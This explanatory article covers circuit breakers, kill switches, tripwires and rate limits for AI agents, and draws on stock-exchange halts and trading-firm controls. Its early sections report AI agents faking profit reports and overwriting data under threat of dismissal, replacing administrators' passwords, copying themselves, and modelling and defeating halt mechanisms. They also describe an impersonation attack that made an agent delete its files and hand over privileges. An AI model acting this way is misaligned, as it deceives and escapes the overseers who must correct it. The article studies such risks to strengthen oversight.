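# Circuit breakers, kill switches and tripwires for automated AI systems

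## What circuit breakers, kill switches and tripwires are

Automated systems can do harm faster than their operators can notice, so engineers have built several kinds of device to slow or stop them. A household circuit breaker, for example, cuts off the current when it rises too high, and someone resets the breaker once the fault is gone. Stock exchanges, power grids and cloud computing services have their own versions. Researchers and lawmakers now want similar devices for AI agents, which are AI models connected to programs that carry out the actions the models choose, such as running code or sending messages.

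### Four devices

In the general sense, a circuit breaker halts or blocks an activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a set limit, usually for a limited time. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes such breakers as put in place beforehand, automatic, and built for a quick reset. His examples are the American rule that halts share trading in a steep fall, the automatic disconnection of power grids when the frequency strays, and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. (The reactor fits the last property badly, since operators may need many hours to bring one back.)

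*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) outlines a circuit breaker for a hypothetical market in which many AI agents trade services. Monitors would track how fast the agents transact with one another, whether one group is hoarding a resource, and how quickly new tools appear. Tiered responses would range from higher transaction costs for a few very fast agents to a pause on all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after someone had identified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. The term "circuit breaker" also refers to a method of training a model to refuse harmful outputs, which changes the model rather than halting a running system.

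A kill switch is a control that lets a person or program stop a system outright, whatever the system is doing. The red button beside an escalator is one. Politicians use the term more loosely. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the measures as blocking suspicious accounts, cutting a system's computing power, disabling one capability, and shutting the model down completely, of which only the last is a kill switch in the strict sense.

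A tripwire is a condition, chosen in advance, that triggers an alarm or a set response when it is met. The same bill contains several. The government could issue an emergency order if an AI system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or if its unintended conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A tripwire based on deaths or damage goes off only after serious harm, so it can limit a disaster but not prevent it.

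A rate limit caps how many actions a system may take in a given time, and throttling a system means imposing or tightening such a limit. A standing rate limit is always in force, so it works before anyone detects a problem.

| Device | What triggers it | Who or what acts | How much it stops | How activity resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | A measured quantity crosses a limit | The mechanism itself | One activity or one part of a system | After a set time or a check |
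| Kill switch | A person's judgement or a program's command | Whoever holds the switch | The whole system | When someone starts it again |
| Tripwire | A condition chosen in advance comes true | An alarm, or the response attached to it | Nothing by itself | Depends on the response |
| Rate limit | Nothing; the cap always applies | The mechanism itself | Only actions above the cap | By itself, in the next period |

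Real systems combine these mechanisms. For example, a tripwire may tighten a rate limit and alert a person, who may then use the kill switch.

### The six steps of a halt

A full halt has six steps: measure something, compare it with a limit, decide, cut the activity, reach a safe state, and restart. Chemical plants have an explicit version of the first five. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, describes their automatic shutdown layer, in which sensors take readings, a logic unit checks them against a threshold, and if a reading exceeds it, valves open or close to put the plant into a safe state its designers defined beforehand. Any step can fail, and a good mechanism at one step does not make up for a bad one at another.

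Measurement fails when the instrument is wrong or late. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Air France Flight 447, where ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors and the unreliable readings eventually led to the loss of the aircraft. An AI agent may also write the records its overseers measure. Perez reports a test in which AI agents doing financial work, under threat of dismissal, faked profit reports and overwrote the raw data, so a circuit breaker relying on those reports would not have tripped.

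Comparison fails when the limit is set in the wrong place or on the wrong quantity. In one of Perez's scenarios, an assistant drifts away from its task one reasonable step at a time, so it never crosses a limit that applies to single steps. An attacker may also tamper with the logic that makes the comparison. In 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that was designed to reprogram the safety controllers, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

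A machine or a person may make the decision, and both get it wrong. Chin and colleagues recount how an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her in 2018, but its software failed to classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. People often carry on even when they have the right information and a clear rule. Airline rules require pilots to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of such approaches, according to the aviation research that Perez cites.

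Then a person or a mechanism has to interrupt the activity at a stop point, a place in the system where that is possible. For an AI agent, the stop point might be the model, the program that runs it, a credential, a server or the power supply. Perez points out that a model's output does nothing until the program executes it, and that the program is ordinary software, which people can stop by revoking a password or severing a connection, whatever the model produces. The interruption fails if the control is broken, or if the control works but the activity no longer passes through that point.

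A safe state is a condition in which the stopped system does no further harm, including harm from the stop itself. Gruetzemacher wants every breaker to fail safe, meaning that if the breaker itself is compromised, the system is disconnected by default. This is sensible for a software agent that controls no physical equipment, but it can be dangerous for one that does. Perez explains that abruptly halting a chemical reactor, for example, can release heat and pressure that the running process was keeping under control.

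A restart rule sets the conditions under which a halted system may run again. Without one, the decision falls to whoever is losing money from the stoppage. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting the containment of an AI system without first removing the threat puts everyone back where they were before the halt.

### Losing control and getting it back

Definitions of "loss of control" differ on whether control can be regained. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not require the loss to be permanent. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report required that there be no clear path to regaining control. The 2026 edition, whose definition Gruetzemacher adopts, required that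 regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) noticed this split in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and proposed degrees instead. They sort events by severity and by persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss of control is difficult and perhaps very expensive to contain, and a "strict" one is permanent. Circuit breakers and kill switches are for the first two. A loss of control is therefore temporary if the people responsible for an automated system at first cannot direct or stop the harm it is doing, but later can. Nobody can apply this definition with confidence during the event, because persistence only becomes clear afterwards.

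Three tests settle whether people have restored control:

1. The harmful activity has ended everywhere, including in copies and in tasks the system handed to others.
2. It does not resume by itself.
3. People can again decide what the system does.

The last test, whether people have regained control, is the easiest to forget. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and they include the power to change goals. If an agent replaces the administrators' passwords and then goes idle for good, its activity has ended but the administrators still lack control. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to a particular party. A company may regain control of its servers while customers whose files an agent published have not regained control of those files.

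### The arithmetic of delay

Response time runs from the start of the harmful activity to its actual end, so it includes detection, decision and action together. If r(t) is the rate of harmful actions at time t, and T is the response time, the harm done before the halt is the rate summed over that time:

H = ∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt, which for a constant rate is simply H = r × T.

A hypothetical agent performs 10 harmful actions a second, and its company needs 30 minutes to notice the problem, decide to act and stop the agent. In that time, the agent takes 18,000 actions. A cap of 10 actions a minute would reduce the total to 300. Without the cap, the company would have to respond within 30 seconds to get the same result, which few organisations could do if a person had to make the decision.

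Most of a response time usually passes before anyone uses the switch. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught and tightened around his throat. Perez describes surveillance video in which riders pass him for more than twenty minutes, with the marked stop button beside them, before an employee stops the machine. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. The response was faster because someone pressed the button sooner, though two incidents cannot prove that the campaign was the reason.

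Growth makes delay much more expensive. Let the agent's activity double every ten minutes, say because it starts copies of itself. At 10 actions a second it takes 6,000 actions in the first ten minutes, 12,000 in the next ten and 24,000 in the ten after that, or 42,000 in half an hour. In general, with a starting rate r₀ and a doubling interval d, the total after n intervals is

H = r₀ × d × (2ⁿ − 1).

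Each interval adds more actions than all the earlier ones combined. A response that takes 30 minutes lets through 42,000 actions, one that takes 40 minutes lets through 90,000, and one that takes an hour lets through 378,000.

A rate limit on each copy does not solve this problem. If each copy is limited to 10 actions a minute and the number of copies doubles every ten minutes, a single initial copy leads to a total of 700 actions after half an hour and 409,500 after two hours. A limit of 10 actions a minute on all copies combined would allow only 1,200 in two hours. The combined limit has to be enforced at a point that every copy must pass through, if there is one.

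The formula counts all actions equally, though they are seldom equally harmful. If an agent's first action deletes the only copy of a database, no response is fast enough to prevent the loss. Preventing it requires never giving the agent permission to delete the database.

### False trips and missed trips

A false trip is a halt when nothing is wrong, and a missed trip is a failure to halt when something is. Unless the measurement improves, a designer can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. Lowering the limit at which a breaker trips, for example, catches more real problems but also interrupts more harmless activity.

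An emergency stop that is easy to find is also easy to misuse. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators, because a sudden stop can throw riders off their feet and officials feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled her. Stop commands for software can be misused too. Perez mentions an AI agent that would obey a stop command from anyone. When a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, he got the agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges.

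Decision theory gives the limit at which an operator should halt a system. If F is the cost of a false trip, M the cost of a missed one, and p the probability that something is wrong, then halting costs (1 − p) × F on average and continuing costs p × M. Halting is therefore better whenever p is greater than F / (F + M). If a false trip costs $1,000 and a missed one $99,000, the operator should halt whenever the chance of trouble is above 1%, and should expect the great majority of halts near that limit to be false. The overall share of false alarms depends on how rare real trouble is. People dislike a mechanism whose halts are mostly false, and tend to switch it off.

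A first response with a small F is therefore valuable, because weak evidence is enough to justify it. This supports the tiers proposed by Tomašev and colleagues, which throttle a system on suspicion and pause it on better evidence. The system also keeps acting while an operator checks an alarm. In the doubling example, an operator who spends ten more minutes confirming an alarm at the half-hour mark allows 48,000 further actions.

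F is enormous for the largest shutdowns. Gruetzemacher considers shutting down power and production across whole regions to stop an AI system, and thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable there because a false trip could itself be a catastrophe. He makes an exception for cases where people have already lost the ability to carry out the shutdown themselves. This exception is troubling because the breaker would have to be armed in advance, and could trip falsely during all the years in which nothing is wrong.

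### Systems that adapt and systems that run in many places

So far we have assumed that the system behaves the same whether or not a halting mechanism is monitoring it, and that it runs mostly in one place. Halting becomes much harder when those assumptions don't hold.

An adaptive system changes its behaviour in response to the mechanism, by learning, planning or anticipation. A train resists stopping only through momentum, as Perez puts it, while a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it. But a system can adapt without being that capable, or hostile. Traders who expect an exchange to halt may hurry to sell before it does. An agent that learns it is limited to 10 messages a minute may put more into each message, which keeps the count within the limit but increases the harm per action.

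Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents, where the danger is that things move too fast or depend on one another too tightly. For an adversary, he recommends deliberate, escalating measures that stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. He concedes that the two kinds of incident overlap. This matters a lot in practice because the response has to begin before anyone knows which kind it is.

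A distributed system runs in several places, so stopping one part leaves others running. An AI agent can become distributed by delegating work, which is why Tomašev and colleagues want overseers to keep reliable track of every subprocess an agent has started or passed to another agent. Perez writes that the authority to stop such a system is also divided, since the developer, the company deploying the agent and the server operator can each stop only part of it.

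The time taken to shut down a system is therefore measured until its last part stops. Stopping only some of the parts helps less than it appears to if the rest can grow. If the number of copies doubles every ten minutes, an operator who shuts down seven of eight copies gains half an hour, because the remaining copy will have become eight again by then.

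## Trading halts triggered by price moves

American shares trade on more than a dozen exchanges, so a halt on just one would mostly move trading elsewhere. The exchanges therefore share two kinds of circuit breaker. One stops all share trading when the whole market falls steeply, and the other stops trading in a single share when its price moves too fast. Both have tripped in crises, and the exchanges recorded the events to the second.

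### Market-wide halts

The exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost 22.6% in one day in October 1987. Today's halts depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, has fallen since the previous day's close.

- A fall of 7% (Level 1) stops trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes.
- A fall of 13% (Level 2) does the same.
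- A fall of 20% (Level 3) ends trading for the day.

If the index closed at 5,000 yesterday, today's limits are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. Levels 1 and 2 can each trip only once a day, and neither can trip at or after 3:25 p.m., because the market closes at 4:00.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, asked a group of exchanges and trading firms to study the rule. The group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how a halt happens. A central data processor receives a new index value every second and compares it with the three limits. When the index crosses a limit, the processor alerts the exchanges, and each share's primary listing exchange, where the company is listed, issues a halt for that share. Fifteen minutes later, that exchange starts to reopen trading in the share.

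Finding the right limits took decades. The first were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, which in 1988 meant 12% and 19%. But a fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage as the index rises. In January 1997 the exchanges raised the first limit to 350 points, then about 5.4%, but by October that was only 4.5%. On October 27 the Dow fell that far and trading stopped for half an hour. When trading resumed, the index dropped another 200 points in 24 minutes, which tripped the second limit and closed the market early. SEC staff concluded that the limits were too low. The Dow had fallen by as large a percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little sign that buyers had run out. After this false trip, the exchanges raised the limits to 10%, 20% and 30%. Those proved too high in 2010, so the exchanges chose the present limits in 2012.

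### Price bands for single shares

The rules for single shares, called "limit up-limit down" (LULD), set a band around each share's recent price and forbid trades outside it. According to the exchanges' website for the LULD Plan, the reference price for the band is the average price of the share's trades over the last five minutes. For shares above $3, the band extends 5% either side of the reference price for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10% for most others. The 5% band doubles to 10% in the last 25 minutes of the day.

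Suppose a large company's trades over the past five minutes averaged $40.00, so its price bands are $38.00 and $42.00. A big seller then pushes the price down until, at 11:00:00, the cheapest shares on offer are 5,000 at $38.00, the lower band. The stock enters a "limit state", in which trading continues within the bands. If buyers take all 5,000 shares or the sellers withdraw them within 15 seconds, the processor calculates new bands and trading continues without a pause. If 2,000 shares are still on offer at 11:00:15, the primary listing exchange declares a five-minute pause.

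Nobody can trade during the pause, but traders can enter and cancel orders. The exchange then holds a reopening auction to find the single price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose buyers want 12,000 shares at $38.60 and sellers offer the same number. The share reopens at $38.60 at 11:05:15, and that price becomes the new reference price, with bands at $36.67 and $40.53.

The 15-second wait is meant to reduce false trips by giving a price that slips briefly time to recover without a pause. The bands also move with the market. Under the LULD Plan's legal text, *Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility*, the processor updates the reference price whenever the average has moved by 1% or more, but no more than once every 30 seconds.

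The bands therefore catch fast moves but miss slow ones. If a share falls steadily by 1% a minute, its five-minute average is only about 2.5% above the current price, or about 3.5% just before an update. The share never reaches a 5% band, yet it loses 45% of its value in an hour. The market-wide rule, by contrast, uses a reference price that stays fixed all day, so it measures how far prices have fallen, regardless of speed. A firm can also lose a large amount of money while most prices stay within their limits, as Knight Capital did in 2012 when its software sent out a large number of unintended orders.

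A bad reference price causes false trips. In a filing with the SEC (2016), the exchanges reported that most pauses had been in shares that were barely trading. If a share had no opening trade, its first reference price was the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. For a share with a buyer at $10 and a seller at $20, the midpoint is $15 and a 10% band has a lower limit of $13.50, so a normal price of $11 would be out of bounds. The exchanges changed the rule so that the first reference price for such a share is its previous closing price.

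### Five seconds in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and rebounded within minutes in what is now called the flash crash. A fund manager wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the manager used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Panic raises trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster as the market got worse.

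FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts. Investors who were selling to reduce their holdings, including the one using the algorithm, sold a net total of about 80,000, while investors who wanted to hold the contracts bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 a CME mechanism called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers came in, and the futures began to recover, followed by the largest S&P 500 fund.

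Stop Logic is designed to interrupt a chain reaction of automatic sales by pausing trading. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which sell once the price falls to a set level, and each sale can push the price down to the next order's level. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no order could be filled (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). This gave potential buyers time to place orders while the price stood still.

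CME Group (2010) credited the pause with starting the recovery, though it was judging its own product. One good reason to believe it is that the fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, while prices were already rising, so the big seller stopping cannot be what started the recovery. But a breaker that trips on extreme price moves will usually trip near the bottom of any brief crash, so we would expect prices to recover straight afterwards even if the pause did nothing. The pause probably helped, but with a single event and no comparison, nobody can say how much. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the two regulators thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds could be too short after major news.

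The pause did not stop individual shares from falling. As the futures began to recover, buyers withdrew from many shares and funds. A few of these traded at a penny, because the best orders left were placeholders that some trading firms had entered at prices they never expected anyone to accept. More than 300 securities swung by over 60%, according to Financial Advisor.

The market-wide breaker did not trigger during the crash because the Dow fell about 9%, just short of the 10% limit. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered a halt, because the rules at the time allowed no Level 1 halt after 2:30 p.m., and the steepest part of the fall began at 2:32. IEX (2020), itself an exchange, recalls a consensus afterwards that a halt would have been better.

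### Four halts in March 2020

The current market-wide limits first halted trading as COVID-19 spread, and did so four times in eight trading days. The figures in this table come from the Working Group.

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | Day's lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
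| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

These halts worked as a way of stopping trading, and people often cite them as a success. Trading in all of the more than 9,000 listed securities stopped promptly, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But there is little sign that the halts turned the market round. The index fell further after each one, and on three of the four days it closed below the level at which the halt began. The big rallies came on days without a halt. The index rose 9.3% on 13 March and 6% on 17 March, when the Federal Reserve announced support for short-term debt markets.

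The halts may still have calmed trading without raising prices. The Working Group measured how much the quoted price of a typical share jumped from one second to the next. The jumps were unusually large on the halt days, but soon after trading reopened they shrank to about the level of other turbulent days that spring. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. However, its members ran the exchanges or traded on them, and the before-and-after comparison is weak evidence because an opening rush tends to settle down on its own.

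Other studies found more mixed effects. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes in one group around an event with changes in a comparison group. Right after trading reopened, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but trading volume rose and buyers returned to the shares that had fallen hardest. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, found that selling pressure eased and returns became steadier after the halts. Its study also found wider gaps between buying and selling prices, according to Investment Executive.

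The halts stopped every American share at the same moment, so no ordinary share kept trading to show what would have happened without them. No method can fully solve this problem. The halts clearly gave people 15 minutes to think, check their systems and place orders, but the evidence that this improved prices is weak.

### More than a thousand halts in one morning

Heavy selling hit the market at the opening on Monday 24 August 2015. *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a research note by SEC staff, reports that SPY, the largest S&P 500 fund, opened 5.2% below Friday's close, was down 7.8% by 9:35, and had climbed back above its opening price by 9:40.

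SPY had fallen more than 7%, but the market-wide breaker did not trip because the S&P 500 index showed a fall of only 5.2%. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its companies in the index. The index was still using Friday's closing prices for the others, so it understated the fall. The rule failed to do what its designers intended, although a halt might not have helped much, since SPY recovered within ten minutes without one.

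The single-share bands tripped far too often that morning. The SEC counted 1,278 halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

ETFs depend on trading firms to keep their prices in line with the value of their holdings. When a fund is cheaper than the shares it holds, a firm buys the fund, sells the shares and keeps the difference, and its buying pushes the fund's price back up. That morning the firms couldn't do this reliably. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), of the fund manager BlackRock, point out that almost half of NYSE's shares had not yet opened for trading at 9:40. The firms could neither sell those shares nor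 tell what they were worth, so many of them pulled back from trading while investors were rushing to sell.

Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, tested which funds were most likely to pause. They compared trading in 926 ETFs that day, 231 of which paused, with trading in the same funds on four earlier Mondays. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were 7 times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The ratio was 5 for drops in the number of shares on offer or wanted near the current price. The best predictor was how closely a fund normally followed the S&P 500. The quarter that followed it most closely were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that followed it least. These are presumably the funds investors sell first when they want to get out of American shares quickly. Neither a fund's size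 nor its usual daily trading value made a clear difference.

Once a fund had paused, the reopening rules could keep its price wrong. BlackRock counted more halts for rising prices (773) than for falling ones (505). Suppose a fund worth $50 drops to $40 and pauses, and the exchange's auction rules don't let it reopen more than 5% from the last trade. It reopens at $42.00, although everyone knows it is worth more. Buyers push it up to the 5% band at $44.10, and it pauses again. It reopens at $46.31, rises to $48.62 and pauses a third time before it can get back to $50. The three pauses take at least 15 minutes, and anyone who sells in the meantime gets less than the fund is worth.

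A five-minute halt was often too short for the reopening auction to gather enough orders. Trading firms frequently stayed out of these auctions, which kept the cycle of halts going, according to testimony in SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*. Respondents to an industry survey on the SEC's website said that some funds paused again as soon as they reopened, but also that the price bands had prevented a significant number of clearly erroneous trades. The market would therefore not necessarily have done better without the bands.

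The exchanges changed the reopening rules afterwards. Previously, if the primary listing exchange had not reopened a share within ten minutes, other exchanges could start trading it anyway. The amendment that the SEC (2017) approved makes them wait until the primary exchange has reopened it. According to the NYSE's guide, if the reopening auction doesn't produce a price within its permitted range, the pause continues for another five minutes and the range widens. A share may now have one longer pause instead of several short ones with bad prices in between.

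### China's four-day experiment and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both limits tripped on the first day, the second about seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January both tripped again, and trading ended about half an hour after it began. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

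Many people blamed the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt sell sooner and so trigger it. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) provided the theory behind this effect.

A stripped-down example, much simpler than his model, shows how this works. A trader must sell Q shares, some now and the rest in an hour. Selling x shares at once pushes the price down by λx dollars, so the sale costs the trader λx² in lost proceeds. If the price recovers before the second sale, the cheapest plan is to sell half now and half later. Now suppose that with probability q a halt blocks the second sale, and that each share left unsold costs the trader c dollars. The expected cost is

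C(x) = λx² + (1 − q)λ(Q − x)² + qc(Q − x),

and it is lowest when

x = (2(1 − q)λQ + qc) / (2λ(2 − q)).

Let Q be 10,000 shares, λ be $0.0001 and c be $2. With no chance of a halt, the trader sells 5,000 shares now and the price dips by $0.50. With a 50% chance, the trader sells 6,667 shares and the price dips by $0.67. The lower price makes a halt more likely. If the probability of a halt rises to 80%, the trader sells 8,333 shares and the price dips by $0.83, even though nothing about the company has changed.

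The result depends heavily on c, the cost of being stuck. If c is $1, the trader sells 5,000 shares now whatever the chance of a halt. If c is less than $1, a possible halt makes the trader sell fewer shares now. Being stuck for 15 minutes usually costs little, while being stuck overnight in a crash can cost a lot. So a magnet effect is most likely near a limit that closes the market for the day, as China's second limit did. That limit was also only two percentage points below the first, and the 15-minute halt gave every trader time to notice how close it was.

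*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) derives a magnet effect in a different way. In its model, optimistic and pessimistic investors trade with one another throughout the day. The optimists borrow money to hold extra shares, which is safe only as long as they can sell quickly if bad news arrives. A halt would trap them, so they sell before it happens, and the price has to fall until the pessimists are willing to buy. Near the limit, the pessimists therefore set the price. The breaker makes prices lower and more volatile, and a halt more likely. The extra volatility is worse when the pessimists own little of the market, because the normal price is then close to what the optimists would pay and has further to fall.

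This model leaves out the problems a halt could help with, such as erroneous orders, broken price feeds and panicking traders. It shows that halts can do harm, but it can't be used to judge whether their benefits are larger.

Tests of the magnet effect disagree. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay, 2003) examined intraday prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which then limited each share's daily move to 7%. Prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence that they did so near the lower limit, the one that matters in a crash, was weak. *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers* (Ackert, Church and Jayaraman, 2001) reports on nine small laboratory markets. Traders brought their trades forward when the rule would close the market, but the rule did not affect how far prices strayed from the asset's true value.

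The American evidence is mostly against a magnet effect. A World Federation of Exchanges study of companies near the cut-off for inclusion in the S&P 500 found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts, according to Global Trading. The Working Group cited two days when the S&P 500 came close to a limit without reaching it. On 11 March it fell as much as 6.07% before turning back, short of the 7% limit, and on 16 March it came within a percentage point of the 13% limit.

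The second argument is weak because a magnet effect speeds up selling near a limit, and the lowest point of the day is a poor measure of speed. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, after heavy overnight selling in the futures. The one on 16 March came after a single second, too soon for anyone to anticipate a halt. Theory predicts the strongest effect at the 20% limit, which would close the market for the day. The Working Group drew no conclusion about that limit because the index has never come close to it since the rule took effect.

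The magnet effect doesn't fully explain the fall in Chinese shares. Investors were worried about the economy and the falling currency, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Shanghai shares fell more than 6% on 26 January 2016, after the breaker had been removed. The design was bad even without a magnet effect, because falls of 5% had happened repeatedly in 2015 and false trips were almost certain.

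### Stopping every market at once

Subrahmanyam also concluded that when only one of two linked markets halts, traders move to the other and prices there become more volatile. Proposed halts for markets of AI agents would have the same problem if the agents could trade elsewhere.

The flash crash came close to this case. The NYSE had its own mechanism for slowing trade in a share whose price was moving too fast, but other exchanges could go on trading it. A presentation by staff of the SEC and CFTC (2010) lists a rise in these slowdowns that afternoon, along with declarations of "self-help", by which an exchange stops sending orders to another exchange that is responding too slowly. Each measure protected one exchange, but together they probably left sellers able to reach fewer buyers. The LULD bands were part of the solution because they pause trading in a share on every exchange at once.

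The ICI, the fund industry's association, said at the time that the price bands had halted trading in a uniform way in August 2015, but that the exchanges had different rules for restarting it. A fund and the shares it holds are also one market in practice, and no rule ensured that they would open together. The NYSE proposed longer pauses, common auction rules, and halts coordinated across shares, funds and futures.

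In 2020, stopping futures trading when share trading halted still depended on a telephone call. The CME does not subscribe to the data feed that carries notices of share halts, so its staff joined a conference call with the NYSE and stopped futures trading by hand. This took about a minute each time, which is long in a market where prices move every millisecond, and some 4,400 contracts traded during the four delays. The options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades made after the halts had begun.

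The limits did not match either. Outside regular hours, the CME let share-index futures fall no more than 5%, and they hit that limit before three of the four halts. After that, nobody could trade them at a lower price, just when investors wanted to know how far shares would fall. In October 2020 the CME widened the overnight limit to 7%. It also arranged for futures, which halt at the same time as shares, to resume ten minutes into a 15-minute share halt, so that traders can see five minutes of futures prices before shares reopen.

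A drawback of coordination is that thousands of securities now depend on a single index. If the index is wrong, as it was in August 2015, every exchange relies on the same wrong value. The Working Group recommended that an independent organisation also calculate the S&P 500, and the index's publisher said it intended to arrange this.

### April 2025 and trading through the night

The market-wide breaker did not trip in the next big fall, when the S&P 500 lost 4.8% on 3 April 2025 and 6.0% on 4 April after President Trump announced new tariffs. The index fell about 10.5% over the two days, but the breaker measures each day's fall separately, and neither reached 7%. Whether the breaker should have tripped depends on the purpose of a halt. Trading was heavy but orderly, and a halt would not have made the tariffs any less damaging. Breakers did trip in other countries on 7 April, when the Osaka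 Exchange paused trading in Japanese share-index futures for ten minutes and the Korea Exchange suspended computerised orders for baskets of shares for five minutes.

Longer trading hours may cause more trouble than the choice of percentages. The exchanges wrote the LULD bands for a trading day of 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. In November 2024 the SEC approved a new exchange, 24X, that planned to trade 23 hours a day, and in March 2025 Nasdaq announced plans to trade around the clock on weekdays. Fewer people trade at night, so a single large order can move prices further, and fewer staff are available to handle a halt. The trading firm Optiver had already complained in *Market-wide circuit breakers*, its response to the events of March 2020, that share and futures halts are not coordinated before the market opens. It asked for common rules covering those hours too.

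## Order limits and kill switches inside trading firms

Exchange halts can miss a firm that is trading by mistake at ordinary prices, so firms put their own controls between their trading programs and the exchange. A false trip of these controls disrupts less trading than a false exchange halt, because it stops only one order or one firm.

### Between the program and the exchange

The European Union's standard for firms that trade by algorithm is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. The United Kingdom kept it after leaving the EU. It requires several checks before an order leaves the firm:

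- A price collar blocks orders priced too far from a reference price.
- Order caps block orders that are unusually large, either in value or in number of shares.
- A message limit caps how many orders, changes and cancellations the firm sends.

Suppose a share trades at $40, and a firm sets a 5% price collar, a cap of $1 million per order and a limit of 100 messages a second. The collar blocks a mistyped order to buy at $400, and the cap blocks an order for a million shares. But a faulty program that makes 50 purchases a second, each of 100 shares at $40, passes all three checks and spends $12 million a minute.

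Stopping that program requires a limit on the total. RTS 6 requires firms to block orders that would breach their overall risk limits. It also requires a circuit breaker that counts how many times a trading strategy has run and disables the system after a set number, until a designated employee turns it back on.

RTS 6 requires firms to have a "kill functionality" for emergencies, which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. The firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, since otherwise it could only cancel everything. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, the manual for one trading program, describes a page where users can cancel orders by trader, account or algorithm. The program asks for confirmation first, which adds a short delay but helps prevent accidental cancellations.

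Cancelling orders does less than stopping a system. It can't reverse completed trades, and a program that is still running can send new orders a moment later. It can also harm a firm that has bought shares and is waiting to sell them, because the firm is left holding the shares while the price moves. RTS 6 therefore also requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to have another way of managing the orders and positions left behind.

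A firm that loses its connection to an exchange can't send cancellations. Many exchanges offer to cancel a firm's open orders automatically when the connection drops, but a brief network fault then removes orders the firm wanted to keep. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires exchanges to have their own kill function, for example for when a member is technically unable to delete its orders.

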